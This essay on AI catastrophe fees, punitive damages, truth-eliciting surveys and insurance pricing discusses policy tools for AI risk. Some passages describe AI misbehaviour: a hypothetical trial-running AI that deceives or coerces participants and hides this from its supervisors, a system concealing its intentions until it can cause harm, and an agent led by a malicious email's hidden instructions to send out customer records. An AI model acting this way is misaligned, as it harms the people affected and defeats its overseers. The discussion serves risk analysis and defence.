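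To reward care, an individual fee would have to reflect at least part of that difference. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil proposes a method for courts to use after an accident, but an agency could use it too. For each way a model might cause a disaster, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the model is capable of causing it, and another would estimate the probability that it would do so if capable. If the tests found a 10 percent chance that a model could cause a $10 trillion disaster, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would if it could, the expected harm would be $1 billion. If the fee equalled the expected harm, a developer that halved the second probability would save $500 million.

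For disasters involving human attackers, the agency would also have to estimate whether an attacker could get past the safeguards or steal the model. So it would need evidence about the developer's security, its staff and how it monitors users, as well as tests of the model. Weil still regards the total as a minimum, because evaluators can only test for the routes to disaster they have thought of.

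Weil also doubts that a tax requiring such accurate measurements would be useful. If officials could tell in advance how dangerous each model was, he told AXRP, they could decide whether to allow it. He conceded that they might still want a tax because they wouldn't know how large the benefits were. That is a good reason to have one, since officials considering a ban would have to judge the benefits as well as the risk. With a tax, they need to judge only the risk, and the developer decides whether the model is worth it.

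Trout says in a companion paper that raising the liability cap far beyond $200 billion would probably reduce developers' activity without making them more careful, presumably because they would already have taken the precautions that work. If he is right, a fee for still larger losses would mainly affect activity however well the agency measured care, so a crude fee would do less damage. But he offers no evidence for his claim, and it may not hold for every danger. The precautions that prevent a $200 billion cyberattack may do little to stop a system from escaping human control.

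### Risks that arise after training

Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a fee charged at the start of a training run has to be based on the developer's plans and what happened with its earlier models. Much of the risk also depends on what the developer does after training. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan distinguishes the initial training of a model from enhancing its capabilities, releasing it to the public and using it inside the company.

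Suppose a developer pays a $1 billion fee for a model it plans to keep on its own servers. A year later it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run it and remove the safeguards. If this doubled the expected harm, a fair fee would be $2 billion, but the developer has already paid and the government has promised to cover the developer. The developer could also cut its security budget and keep all the savings while the public bore the extra risk.

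As an incentive for precautions after training, a single charge therefore works like a fixed fee and could be worse than no programme. A developer's main financial reason to be careful would be the chance of a higher fee on its next run. That chance wouldn't influence a developer with no more large runs planned, and it would have little effect if every developer paid the same rate.

Weil (2026) writes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, revealed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment. An official could not have learned of either problem from the amount of compute used in training.

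The programme could fix much of this by charging more than once. Weil's article is about private insurance, but its timetable would also work for a government fee. An insurer would cover all of a developer's operations for a year at a time. It would reassess the price if the developer started a new frontier training run, released a model's weights or found capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. Insurers already do something similar for workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work. They charge a premium based on the employer's estimated payroll and correct it at the end of the year.

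In the same way, the government could treat the training fee as a deposit, refund part of it if the developer never released the model, and charge more if the developer deployed it widely. It would have to collect the charge for publishing weights beforehand, because nobody can recall them once they are public. Security would need regular inspections, because adjusting the fee after a theft would be too late to prevent it.

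### Using the fees for safety research

Trout recommends using the fees to help fund safety research, which companies tend to neglect because their rivals benefit from it too. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, agrees that this problem exists and that holding developers liable won't solve it. For example, if a piece of research costs $3 million and would be worth $2 million to each of three developers, none of them would pay for it alone, although together they would gain twice what it costs.

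Trout's solution is quadratic financing. Developers contribute to the projects they want, and the government tops up each project according to a formula. If the contributions to a project are a, b and c, its total funding is

(√a + √b + √c)².

If three developers give $1 million each, the project receives $9 million, of which the government pays $6 million. If one developer gives $3 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours projects with broad support because a project that several developers are willing to pay for is likely to benefit the whole industry, while a project with one supporter may benefit only that developer.

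It also corrects each developer's incentive to let the others pay. When three developers are each giving $1 million, an extra dollar from one of them raises the project's funding by about $3. If that developer receives a third of the benefit, it gains as much from giving the extra dollar as all three together gain from a dollar of research. It will therefore keep contributing as long as the research is worth its cost to the group.

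The formula is vulnerable to collusion. A developer with $3 million to give could split it among ten friendly companies, each of which would contribute $300,000 in its own name. The project would receive $30 million instead of $3 million. There are few frontier developers, so officials could probably keep out fake contributors by checking who owns each contributor, but deals between real developers would be harder to stop. Suppose two developers each have $2 million for a favourite project. If each funds only its own project, each project receives $2 million. If they agree to split their money evenly between the two projects, each project receives $4 million, half of it from the government. Officials might not be able to tell this deal from a sincere agreement that both projects matter.

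Money spent on research can't compensate victims, so taxpayers would have to pay more of the compensation after a $500 billion disaster. Weil (2024) faces the same choice between research and compensation in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which considers moving part of the damages that developers pay into an AI safety fund.

### Damages for near misses

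Weil would have courts award punitive damages for uninsurable risk after a smaller accident has revealed it. His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, it deceives or coerces others into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants then suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. Weil supposes that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The court would therefore award each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

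He also provides a formula for dividing the punitive damages among plaintiffs:

S = N × (h/H) × (e/E).

S is the plaintiff's award and N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes. The fraction h/H is the plaintiff's share of all harm that courts can compensate. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is related to the catastrophic risk. The value of e is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. E is the average value of e across all compensable injuries. A plaintiff would probably receive more if an AI system had deliberately deceived them than if it had harmed them through a simple mistake.

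The $20 million awards would give the developer the right incentive only if a near miss were certain. If the chance of one were 10 percent, the developer would pay $200 million on average for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The court would have to multiply the awards by ten, for a total of $20 billion. Weil's formula does this if H is the harm expected before deployment. But he also says that estimating H mostly means counting the harm the system actually did, which would leave the awards too low.

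The developer may be unable to pay larger awards, which is the problem they were meant to solve. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. If a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion each time, the limit at that ratio is $10 trillion.

| Near misses for every catastrophe | Largest catastrophe that the damages can account for |
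|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion |
| 100 | $1 trillion |
| 1,000 | $10 trillion |

A dangerous AI system capable of hiding its intentions might produce no near misses, behaving well until it could do serious damage. Weil accepts that punitive damages would fail in this case. He told AXRP that he also worries about developers eliminating accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. His formula partly addresses this, because total punitive damages stay the same if compensable accidents become rarer but N doesn't fall. It stops working if the developer prevents all such accidents, since nobody would then have grounds to sue.

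Trout objects that courts would estimate near misses inconsistently. Weil's later work addresses this problem without discussing Trout's programme. He argues that anyone who wants to reduce AI risk has to estimate it, and that a jury will know more than a regulator did because it can see how the system failed. He told AXRP that juries needn't be accurate in each case as long as their errors don't lean in one direction, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average.

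That answer works for small awards but not for very large ones. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, half of juries would award nothing and the other half $40 billion, and the developer can pay at most $30 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer expects to pay only $15 billion. A fixed formula would make awards less erratic. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one in which damages rise with the number of warning signs present in an accident. Weil considers it arbitrary, partly because many of the signs are matters of degree, but he would accept a formula set by legislators if they could find a good one.

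Trout also expects his programme to cause less litigation. In reply to a similar worry, Weil argues that courts can apply strict liability more easily than negligence because they don't have to decide how careful a developer should have been. But that only settles whether the developer is liable, and experts in each case would still have to argue over the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. Billions of dollars could depend on the answer.

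Trout also objects that punitive damages are uncertain and come late, so an overconfident developer might ignore them. Weil would therefore require developers to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious company has to agree to cover the risk before deployment. This would work for awards that insurers can pay. But in his 2026 article he accepts that extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium, because an insurer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe has little more at stake than an auditor.

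Trout's last argument is that his programme would gather what developers know before anything goes wrong, and that developers would learn from the fee which risks they had to reduce to pay less. Weil thinks liability makes better use of this knowledge because developers can look for the cheapest precautions themselves without having to convince an official. But Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, since their findings could be used against them. A fee based on developers' own answers could have a similar effect if honest answers raised it.

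The legal obstacles to Weil's proposal are also serious. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times more in punitive damages than in compensation. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. Weil doesn't expect courts to change these rules on their own, so he would prefer legislation. It would need to come early because developers respond to the awards they expect. Trout's programme would also need legislation, as well as a new agency to run it.

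Weil and Trout disagree much less about the risks that insurers can cover. Both supported compulsory insurance in 2024, and Weil still does. Trout now favours a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies, with compulsory insurance as a fallback. For larger losses, Weil considers public backstops and shared liability among developers, but he still wants punitive damages for near misses.

A public programme could respond to near misses without waiting for a lawsuit. After an incident like the one in the clinical trial, the agency could raise the developer's fees without having to prove malice, and it could spread the increase over several years so that the developer was able to pay. But the developer would also need to pay a fee before any incident, because otherwise it would pay nothing for a system that had no near misses before a catastrophe.

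## Estimating the risk that the fee is based on

A fee that varies with risk can only be as accurate as the risk estimate it is based on, and the company paying the fee knows the most about the risk. Trout's survey is meant to get around this problem by paying experts, including the developers themselves, to reveal what they believe.

### What outsiders can verify

The closest thing to an official estimate today is a report that a developer writes about itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its estimates in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", but setting a fee requires a number. For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the fee would be $100 million a year if "low" meant an annual chance of 1 in 10,000, and $1 billion a year if it meant 1 in 1,000.

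METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would show it if the risk were higher.

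The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples that the company had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public version would therefore probably have been too optimistic. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

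Giving evaluators more access helped less than one might expect. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

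Congress could get around the secrecy by letting an agency demand the evidence and keep it confidential, whereas METR needs the developer's consent. But a law can't make ambiguous evidence clear, and developers make honest mistakes. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, and raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If an agency had asked about that risk during the gap, Anthropic's honest estimate would have been too low.

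Trout sees secrecy as a reason to use a survey, because a developer can state a probability without revealing the research behind it. That seems right, and Anthropic's redactions suggest the advantage is real. But surveys of insiders have their own problems. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the company's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". METR (2026) criticised the wording, sample size and answer options of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. METR accepted the rating only because of evidence from outside the report.

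### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

If experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and none occurs that year, nobody learns much about whether they were right. The agency therefore can't pay them for accuracy. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT published a scoring method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent picks an answer from a list and also predicts what percentage of the others will pick each one. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

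The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

A geometric mean multiplies numbers together instead of adding them, so the geometric mean of 10 percent and 40 percent is 20 percent. Suppose the agency asks experts whether the yearly chance of a certain disaster is above or below 1 percent. If 40 percent of them choose "above 1%" and the geometric mean of their predictions for that share was 25 percent, everyone who chose it earns ln(0.40/0.25), about 0.47. If every expert had predicted exactly 25 percent, those who chose "below 1%" would earn ln(0.60/0.75), about −0.22, because their majority is smaller than the group expected.

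Respondents also receive a score for their predictions. For each possible answer, the agency multiplies the actual share by ln(predicted share / actual share), then adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other scores less. An expert who predicted 25 percent in the example would get −0.05, and one who predicted 10 percent would get −0.31. If the agency gives both scores equal weight, the total over all respondents is always zero.

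The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose all experts start out thinking that the share of experts who privately put the risk above 1 percent is either 20 or 50 percent, with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, an expert who holds that view herself should give the 50 percent case a probability of 71 percent, so she expects 41 percent of experts to agree with her. An expert who puts the risk below 1 percent expects only 32 percent to choose "above 1%". The group's average prediction will lie between 32 and 41 percent, so each of them expects their own answer to be more common than the group predicts.

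| What the expert believes | Expected score for answering "above 1%" | Expected score for answering "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | +0.09 | −0.12 |
| Below 1% | −0.19 | +0.02 |

Both experts do best by telling the truth, even though they disagree and neither knows who is right. The worried expert gains about 0.2 points by being honest.

This result holds only if the other respondents are honest too. According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), Prelec's theorem also assumes that respondents share the same starting beliefs and that those beliefs treat all respondents alike. It further assumes that once the true spread of opinion is known, one respondent's view gives no further information about another's, and that the group is so large that no single answer changes the shares. AI experts would fit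 these assumptions badly. An engineer who has tested an unreleased model has better evidence than a professor who hasn't, and experts at the same company have seen the same results.

The experts could also all lie together. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the method has untruthful equilibria in which experts score at least as well as they would if everyone were honest. In these equilibria, everyone lies and nobody gains by being honest alone. Suppose the agency offers four ranges: below 0.01 percent, 0.01 to 0.1 percent, 0.1 to 1 percent, and above 1 percent. If no expert believes the risk is in the lowest range, every expert could answer one range too low and shift their predictions to match. The pattern of answers, and therefore the scores, would stay the same, but the fee would fall by roughly 90 percent.

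The agency would need such ranges because the method handles only multiple-choice questions. An answer of "0.1 to 1 percent" for a $1 trillion disaster would leave the fee anywhere between $1 billion and $10 billion. Narrower ranges would make the fee more precise, but they would spread the same number of experts over more answers and make the scores less stable.

### Developers' interest in reporting low risk

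Under Trout's proposal, a developer could train a new frontier model only if it had taken part in the latest survey. Developers would have a financial reason to understate the risk, and each would expect the others to do the same. Trout proposes several remedies for this.

The agency could make the rewards for honesty much larger. Suppose 100 respondents put the yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.2 percent on average, and the agency uses that average to set a fee of $2 billion. A developer among them that answers "zero" instead of 0.2 percent lowers its own fee by $20 million. If honesty is worth 0.2 points, as it is to the worried expert above, the agency would have to pay more than $100 million per point to outweigh that saving.

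At that rate, everyone else would risk large losses. If only 20 percent of experts were worried, each worried expert would score −0.51 and owe the agency $51 million. No university researcher would take part on those terms. The agency could reserve the high rate for developers, but they would then have a strong reason to find out beforehand how the others would answer. Trout would bar participants from running their own surveys of experts shortly before the official one, because the method relies on people predicting from private information.

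That ban would not keep experts' opinions private for long, because after the first year developers could work out from the published fees what the last group of experts had said. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train language models, repeats Prelec's warning that the gap between honest and deceptive answers shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is. If everyone in the earlier example became sure that the share of worried experts was either 33 or 37 percent, the gain from honesty would fall from 0.2 points to about 0.004. The reward would then have to be about $5 billion per point to outweigh the same $20 million.

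Alternatively, the agency could ignore a developer's answer when it calculated that developer's own fee. The developer would save nothing by understating the risk, but it could raise its rivals' fees by overstating it. Trout counts this incentive to overstate as an advantage, because it makes an agreement to report low risk hard to sustain. But the incentive could also push the estimate too high. If one developer answered 10 percent instead of 0.2 percent, it would add almost $1 billion to each rival's fee. Using the median answer would limit this effect, since one extreme answer can't move the median far.

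A bigger drawback is that the agency would discard the information it most wanted. Trout includes developers in the survey because they have private information, much of it about their own models. If a developer learned from its tests that its safeguards were failing, its answer would affect every other developer's fee but not its own.

Trout would also have independent experts make up the vast majority of respondents, so that everyone could expect most answers to be honest. This is probably his best defence against lying, though experts may be only partly independent in a field where developers fund research and hire many of the graduates. But it also gives less weight to what developers privately know. If five developers knew that the risk was 2 percent, 95 outsiders believed it was 0.2 percent, and everyone answered honestly, the average would be 0.29 percent. The fee would then be $2.9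 billion when it should be $20 billion.

A different way of combining the answers might preserve some of that knowledge. Prelec and two colleagues proposed in *Nature* in 2017 that a group should choose the answer whose popularity most exceeds what its members predicted. Many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so "Harrisburg" is more popular than the group predicted. Similarly, if 5 percent of experts chose a high-risk answer that the group expected only 1 percent to choose, the agency would have reason to look into it. But it could hardly base a multibillion-dollar fee on five respondents' answers, and the rule would give rivals another way to raise one another's fees.

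Trout recommends deterring collusion with heavy fines for participants who coordinate and modest rewards for whistleblowers. These would deter explicit agreements, which leave emails and witnesses. But a handful of companies that answer the same survey every year may not need an agreement. Each could report a low risk for as long as the others did, and could infer from higher fees than expected that someone had stopped. Suppose five of the 100 respondents are developers, and everyone believes the yearly risk of the $1 trillion disaster is 0.2 percent. If all five developers answered "zero", each would save about $80 million a year, even if its own answer were ignored when setting its fee. A modest reward might not persuade an employee to give up a career and valuable shares to report what could be only a suspicion.

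The scoring can also reward experts for switching to the same answer. If every expert switched to "below 1%" while the average prediction for that answer was still 75%, each would earn ln(1/0.75), or about 0.29. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy* describes a group in training that scored well when it should have scored zero, because its answers had converged but its predictions had not. The agency can prevent this by giving the prediction score equal weight, which makes the payments always sum to zero.

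### Tests of the method

The most direct evidence comes from Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. They asked people which names, brands and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. Anyone who claimed to recognise an invented item was lying, careless or mistaken. In the first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items. Some were promised a chance at $25 if their truth-serum scores were in the top third, some earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, some had both incentives, and some had neither. The second experiment, with 117 students and 60 items, raised the payment per claimed item to 25 cents and showed participants their earnings after each answer.

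| Incentives | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Invented items "recognised", second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% |
| Paid to exaggerate | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost entirely cancelled the effect of paying people to exaggerate. In the first experiment, they still recognised about as many real items as people with no incentives did, so the serum didn't just make them more cautious about everything. Scores were fairly stable with only 10 to 36 respondents, so the theorem's requirement of a large group may matter less in practice.

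In a third experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people according to scores from the earlier study without explaining how the payments worked. Participants claimed to know fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned that honesty earned them more. In a fourth experiment, 70 people received a small payment for each item they claimed to know. Those who had sworn an oath to tell the truth claimed to know 52 percent of the invented items, compared with 21 percent for those with truth-serum payments.

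In the last experiment, which concerned opinions, participants voted on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to a federal arts agency. When the vote was binding, 44 percent were in favour. When it was hypothetical, 76 percent were, but truth-serum payments brought this down to 47 percent. An earlier study by Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect. The method reduced this kind of bias but removed it only when participants first saw a demonstration.

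The method has also worked on professionals with something to hide. In 2012 John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. In the control group, 0.6 percent admitted falsifying data, compared with 1.7 percent when truthful answers earned larger donations to charity. That survey was anonymous, however, and an agency that left out each developer's answer when setting that developer's fee would have to know which developer gave which answer.

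This evidence is encouraging about small temptations to lie. Weaver and Prelec set the payments so that people could expect to earn more by being honest. In the first experiment, someone who claimed to know everything could earn an extra $4.17 but would put at risk an expected reward of $8.33. A developer could face a temptation millions of times as large.

In the same experiment, people who were paid only to exaggerate claimed to recognise invented items more often than the group had predicted. The truth serum would have given those false claims +0.23 and honest denials only +0.08. The scores could likewise reward developers for lying if most of them understated the risk and other respondents did not expect it.

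The method also cannot correct a sincere mistake. Even with truth-serum payments, 54 percent of students in the second experiment claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", and 43 percent claimed to know a nonexistent film called *Sister Act 3*, probably because the names resembled real ones. No one knows the chance of an AI catastrophe as directly as they know whether a name seems familiar to them.

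Later research has tested the method on questions whose answers can be checked. Prelec's laboratory at MIT has applied it to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. In the 2017 *Nature* paper, on questions such as state capitals and the prices of artworks, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to about 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. In these tests, somebody in the group usually knew the answer or had relevant expertise, which may not be true for questions about AI catastrophes.

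### How far experts disagree

Experts who answer honestly still give very different estimates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 percent. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

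The answers depended on the question's wording, which is a problem for setting fees by survey. When the question was about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent, higher than for the broader question. But the broader question included that outcome, so the narrower one can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two versions, and most had probably never worked out a careful estimate. A fee based on their answers would have doubled with the change in wording.

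In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI specialists with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events over shorter periods. Participants wrote forecasts and then spent months debating them. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 percent and 2.1 percent. Both this tournament and the survey by Grace and colleagues predate today's models, so the estimates may have changed, but the gap between the groups is unlikely to have disappeared, since the debate did little to narrow it.

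How much this disagreement affects the fee depends on which disasters the fee covers. If it covers human extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, and the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent implies a fee of about $3.9 trillion a year, and the specialists' 3 percent implies about $31 trillion. No group of developers could pay either amount, so either fee would stop frontier development and the disagreement would make no practical difference.

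It would make a great difference for a disaster that developers could pay fees for. Suppose experts disagreed as much about the $1 trillion disaster as these two groups did about extinction, with half of a 100-member panel estimating a yearly risk of 0.2 percent and the other half eight times as much. The sceptics' estimate implies a fee of $2 billion a year, and the worried experts' estimate implies $16 billion, about as much as Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

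Trout leaves open how the agency should combine such answers. The average would give a fee of $9 billion, and the geometric mean about $5.7 billion. The median would be $2 billion with 51 sceptics on the panel and $16 billion with 49, so replacing two people could change the fee by $14 billion. Whoever chose the panel would have great influence over the fee, and developers would soon lobby over appointments.

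The choice of estimate would also affect safety. A precaution that halved the risk would save a developer $1 billion a year in fees under the sceptics' estimate and $8 billion under the worried experts' estimate. If the precaution cost $3 billion a year, the developer would pay for it only if the agency gave substantial weight to the worried experts' estimate.

### Asking insurers what a disaster would cost

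Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, the US government shares insurers' largest losses, and the Treasury makes companies estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. In AI Frontiers, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI.

Each year, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate the losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they use malware to attack a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore its service. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected. Insurers estimate the total losses, then how much would fall within their deductibles, how much above that they would share with the government, and how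 much the government would pay.

The Treasury began collecting data in this way in 2016 and made it compulsory in 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. At least 90 percent of the relevant companies respond, and an outside firm combines their figures so that the Treasury sees only anonymous totals. Carpenter and colleagues cite estimates that more than 700 companies took part in 2017. A comparable exercise at Lloyd's had 57 participants in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs only about $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Losses exceeded $240 billion in one scenario, in which an attack on nuclear power plants released large amounts of radioactive material.

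Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be much larger than these attacks, and that one disaster could set off others. But they argue that insurers already know how to estimate much of the damage, because a pandemic or a long power cut costs about the same whether or not AI helped to cause it. This is a good argument for using the exercise to estimate the size of losses, a task that Trout's programme would otherwise leave to officials.

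The Treasury would have to adapt the questions it asks insurers, though. Insurers know most about losses that their policies cover, and many are now excluding AI. If the Treasury asked only what insurers would have to pay, their estimates would fall as the exclusions spread, even though the harm to the public stayed the same. It would also need estimates for deaths and other losses that nobody had insured.

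The exercise is much less useful for estimating probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues expect careful underwriting to reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes and so calm exaggerated fears. But in the part of the exercise they describe, insurers assume that the attack has happened and estimate what it would cost. This can correct an inflated damage figure, but it doesn't show how likely the attack is.

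The fee depends on both the cost of an AI disaster and its annual probability. If insurers agreed that a disaster would cost $240 billion, the fee would be $24 million a year at a probability of 1 in 10,000 and $2.4 billion a year at 1 in 100. The Treasury could also ask insurers to estimate the probability, but unless they had inspected the developers, they would be guessing about models they had never seen.

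## How private insurers price and reduce risk

Weil argues that an insurer can cover a disaster without knowing its exact probability, as long as it can set a price at which it is willing to take on the risk. That price can be high where the evidence is thin. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. Because an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much, it has a stronger reason to find out how dangerous a developer is than most experts answering a survey. It can also act on what it finds, for example by refusing cover until the developer fixes a fault.

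### The tools of a liability insurer

In his 2025 article, Trout collects the methods insurers have used to make their customers safer. Each has a plausible counterpart for frontier AI developers.

| Tool | Example from another industry | Possible use with a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual premium | Car insurers offer discounts to drivers who accept monitoring | A lower premium for better security or test results |
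| Deductible | A motorist pays the first part of each repair bill | The developer pays the first $200 million of any claim |
| Inspection | Nuclear insurers send engineers to reactors | Repeated tests of models and checks on how the company guards them |
| Condition of cover | Cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login | No cover unless the developer isolates dangerous tests from the internet |
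| Refusal | Insurers excluded losses from the Y2K computer bug and pressed companies to fix their software | No cover for a model whose safeguards fail in testing |
| Shared research | Malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims | A common database of accidents and near misses |
| Lobbying | Car insurers campaigned for compulsory airbags | Support for a law requiring a safeguard that has worked |

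An insurer can profit from reducing its customers' risk because, once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out on any claim it prevents. Lower risk also allows it to charge less and win customers, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it. An insurer might still worry that a customer will become safe enough to stop buying cover, but customers can't do this if insurance is compulsory.

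Insurers can use individual premiums to identify careful customers and make them more careful. In an American study that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and they became another 30 percent safer while monitored. AI developers that agreed to monitoring would probably also be safer than average already, so an insurer couldn't attribute the whole difference between monitored and unmonitored developers to the monitoring.

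Deductibles are more controversial. According to Trout, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a deductible is an absence of insurance, since it only leaves part of the loss with the policyholder. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size suggests. Either way, a deductible would do little to prevent catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer anyway. It would mainly encourage the developer to prevent smaller accidents, some of which might have the same causes as catastrophes.

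The best example of shared research comes from medicine. In the 1970s, rising premiums led American malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society to pool confidential claims and use them to work out better practices. Insurers then cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for anaesthetists who adopted these practices. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other advances in medicine presumably helped, but the project is widely regarded as a major cause. The project had a steady supply of claims to study, but frontier developers would have to learn about catastrophes almost entirely from near misses.

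Insurers have often turned their safety requirements into law. In 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical equipment, which was then a new cause of fires. In the 1990s UL investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and published a standard for it in 1996. The national electrical code required the device three years later. American home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though the device can't have caused all of that decline.

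Building codes spread in a similar way. Private organisations write model codes, which become binding only when a state or local government adopts them. CSIS explains that governments nearly always do so because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices accordingly. Insurers have a commercial reason to prefer laws to their own rules, because customers cannot avoid a legally required safeguard by switching to a more lenient insurer.

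Lobbying can also work against safety, because a liability insurer would pay fewer claims if courts or legislatures made it harder to sue its customers. Trout takes this worry seriously but points to a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had much influence on them.

### Pricing an AI system

In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues describe how insurers could apply these methods to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. An underwriter, the person who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, would begin by asking what the agent is allowed to do, such as whether it can make payments or only recommend them, and whether a person can stop it. A useful check is the "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three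 abilities: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and sending information out or making important internal changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, follow the instructions hidden in it and send a customer's records to a thief.

The underwriter would then want tests, because companies often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Standard benchmarks make it easy to compare systems but are too general for pricing a particular use. Performance evaluations measure how often an agent makes mistakes in the job it will do. In red teaming, experts try to make the system misbehave. In chaos testing, which is meant for groups of agents, testers corrupt one agent's output and watch whether the others contain or spread the error. Insurers would have to repeat the tests during a policy because the systems and the methods of attacking them change every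 few months.

The report also provides a formula for the premium:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin).

The first three terms give the expected loss. Suppose an airline's AI customer-service agent has 10 million conversations a year and makes a harmful error in one of every 10,000, at an average cost of $2,000. The airline can expect 1,000 errors a year, costing $2 million. The insurer might adjust this figure in turn by taking off 20 percent because staff approve large refunds, adding 20 percent for the sector, and adding 25 percent for accumulation, the risk that many customers will make claims at once. This gives $2.4 million. If the insurer's profit margin is 20 percent of the premium, the premium is $3 million.

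If the airline halved the error rate, its premium would fall by $1.5 million a year. The insurer could confirm the improvement by running the agent through thousands of trial conversations, rather than waiting for years of claims. Trout similarly argues in his reply to sceptics that although AI has almost no loss record, insurers can stress-test a live AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant.

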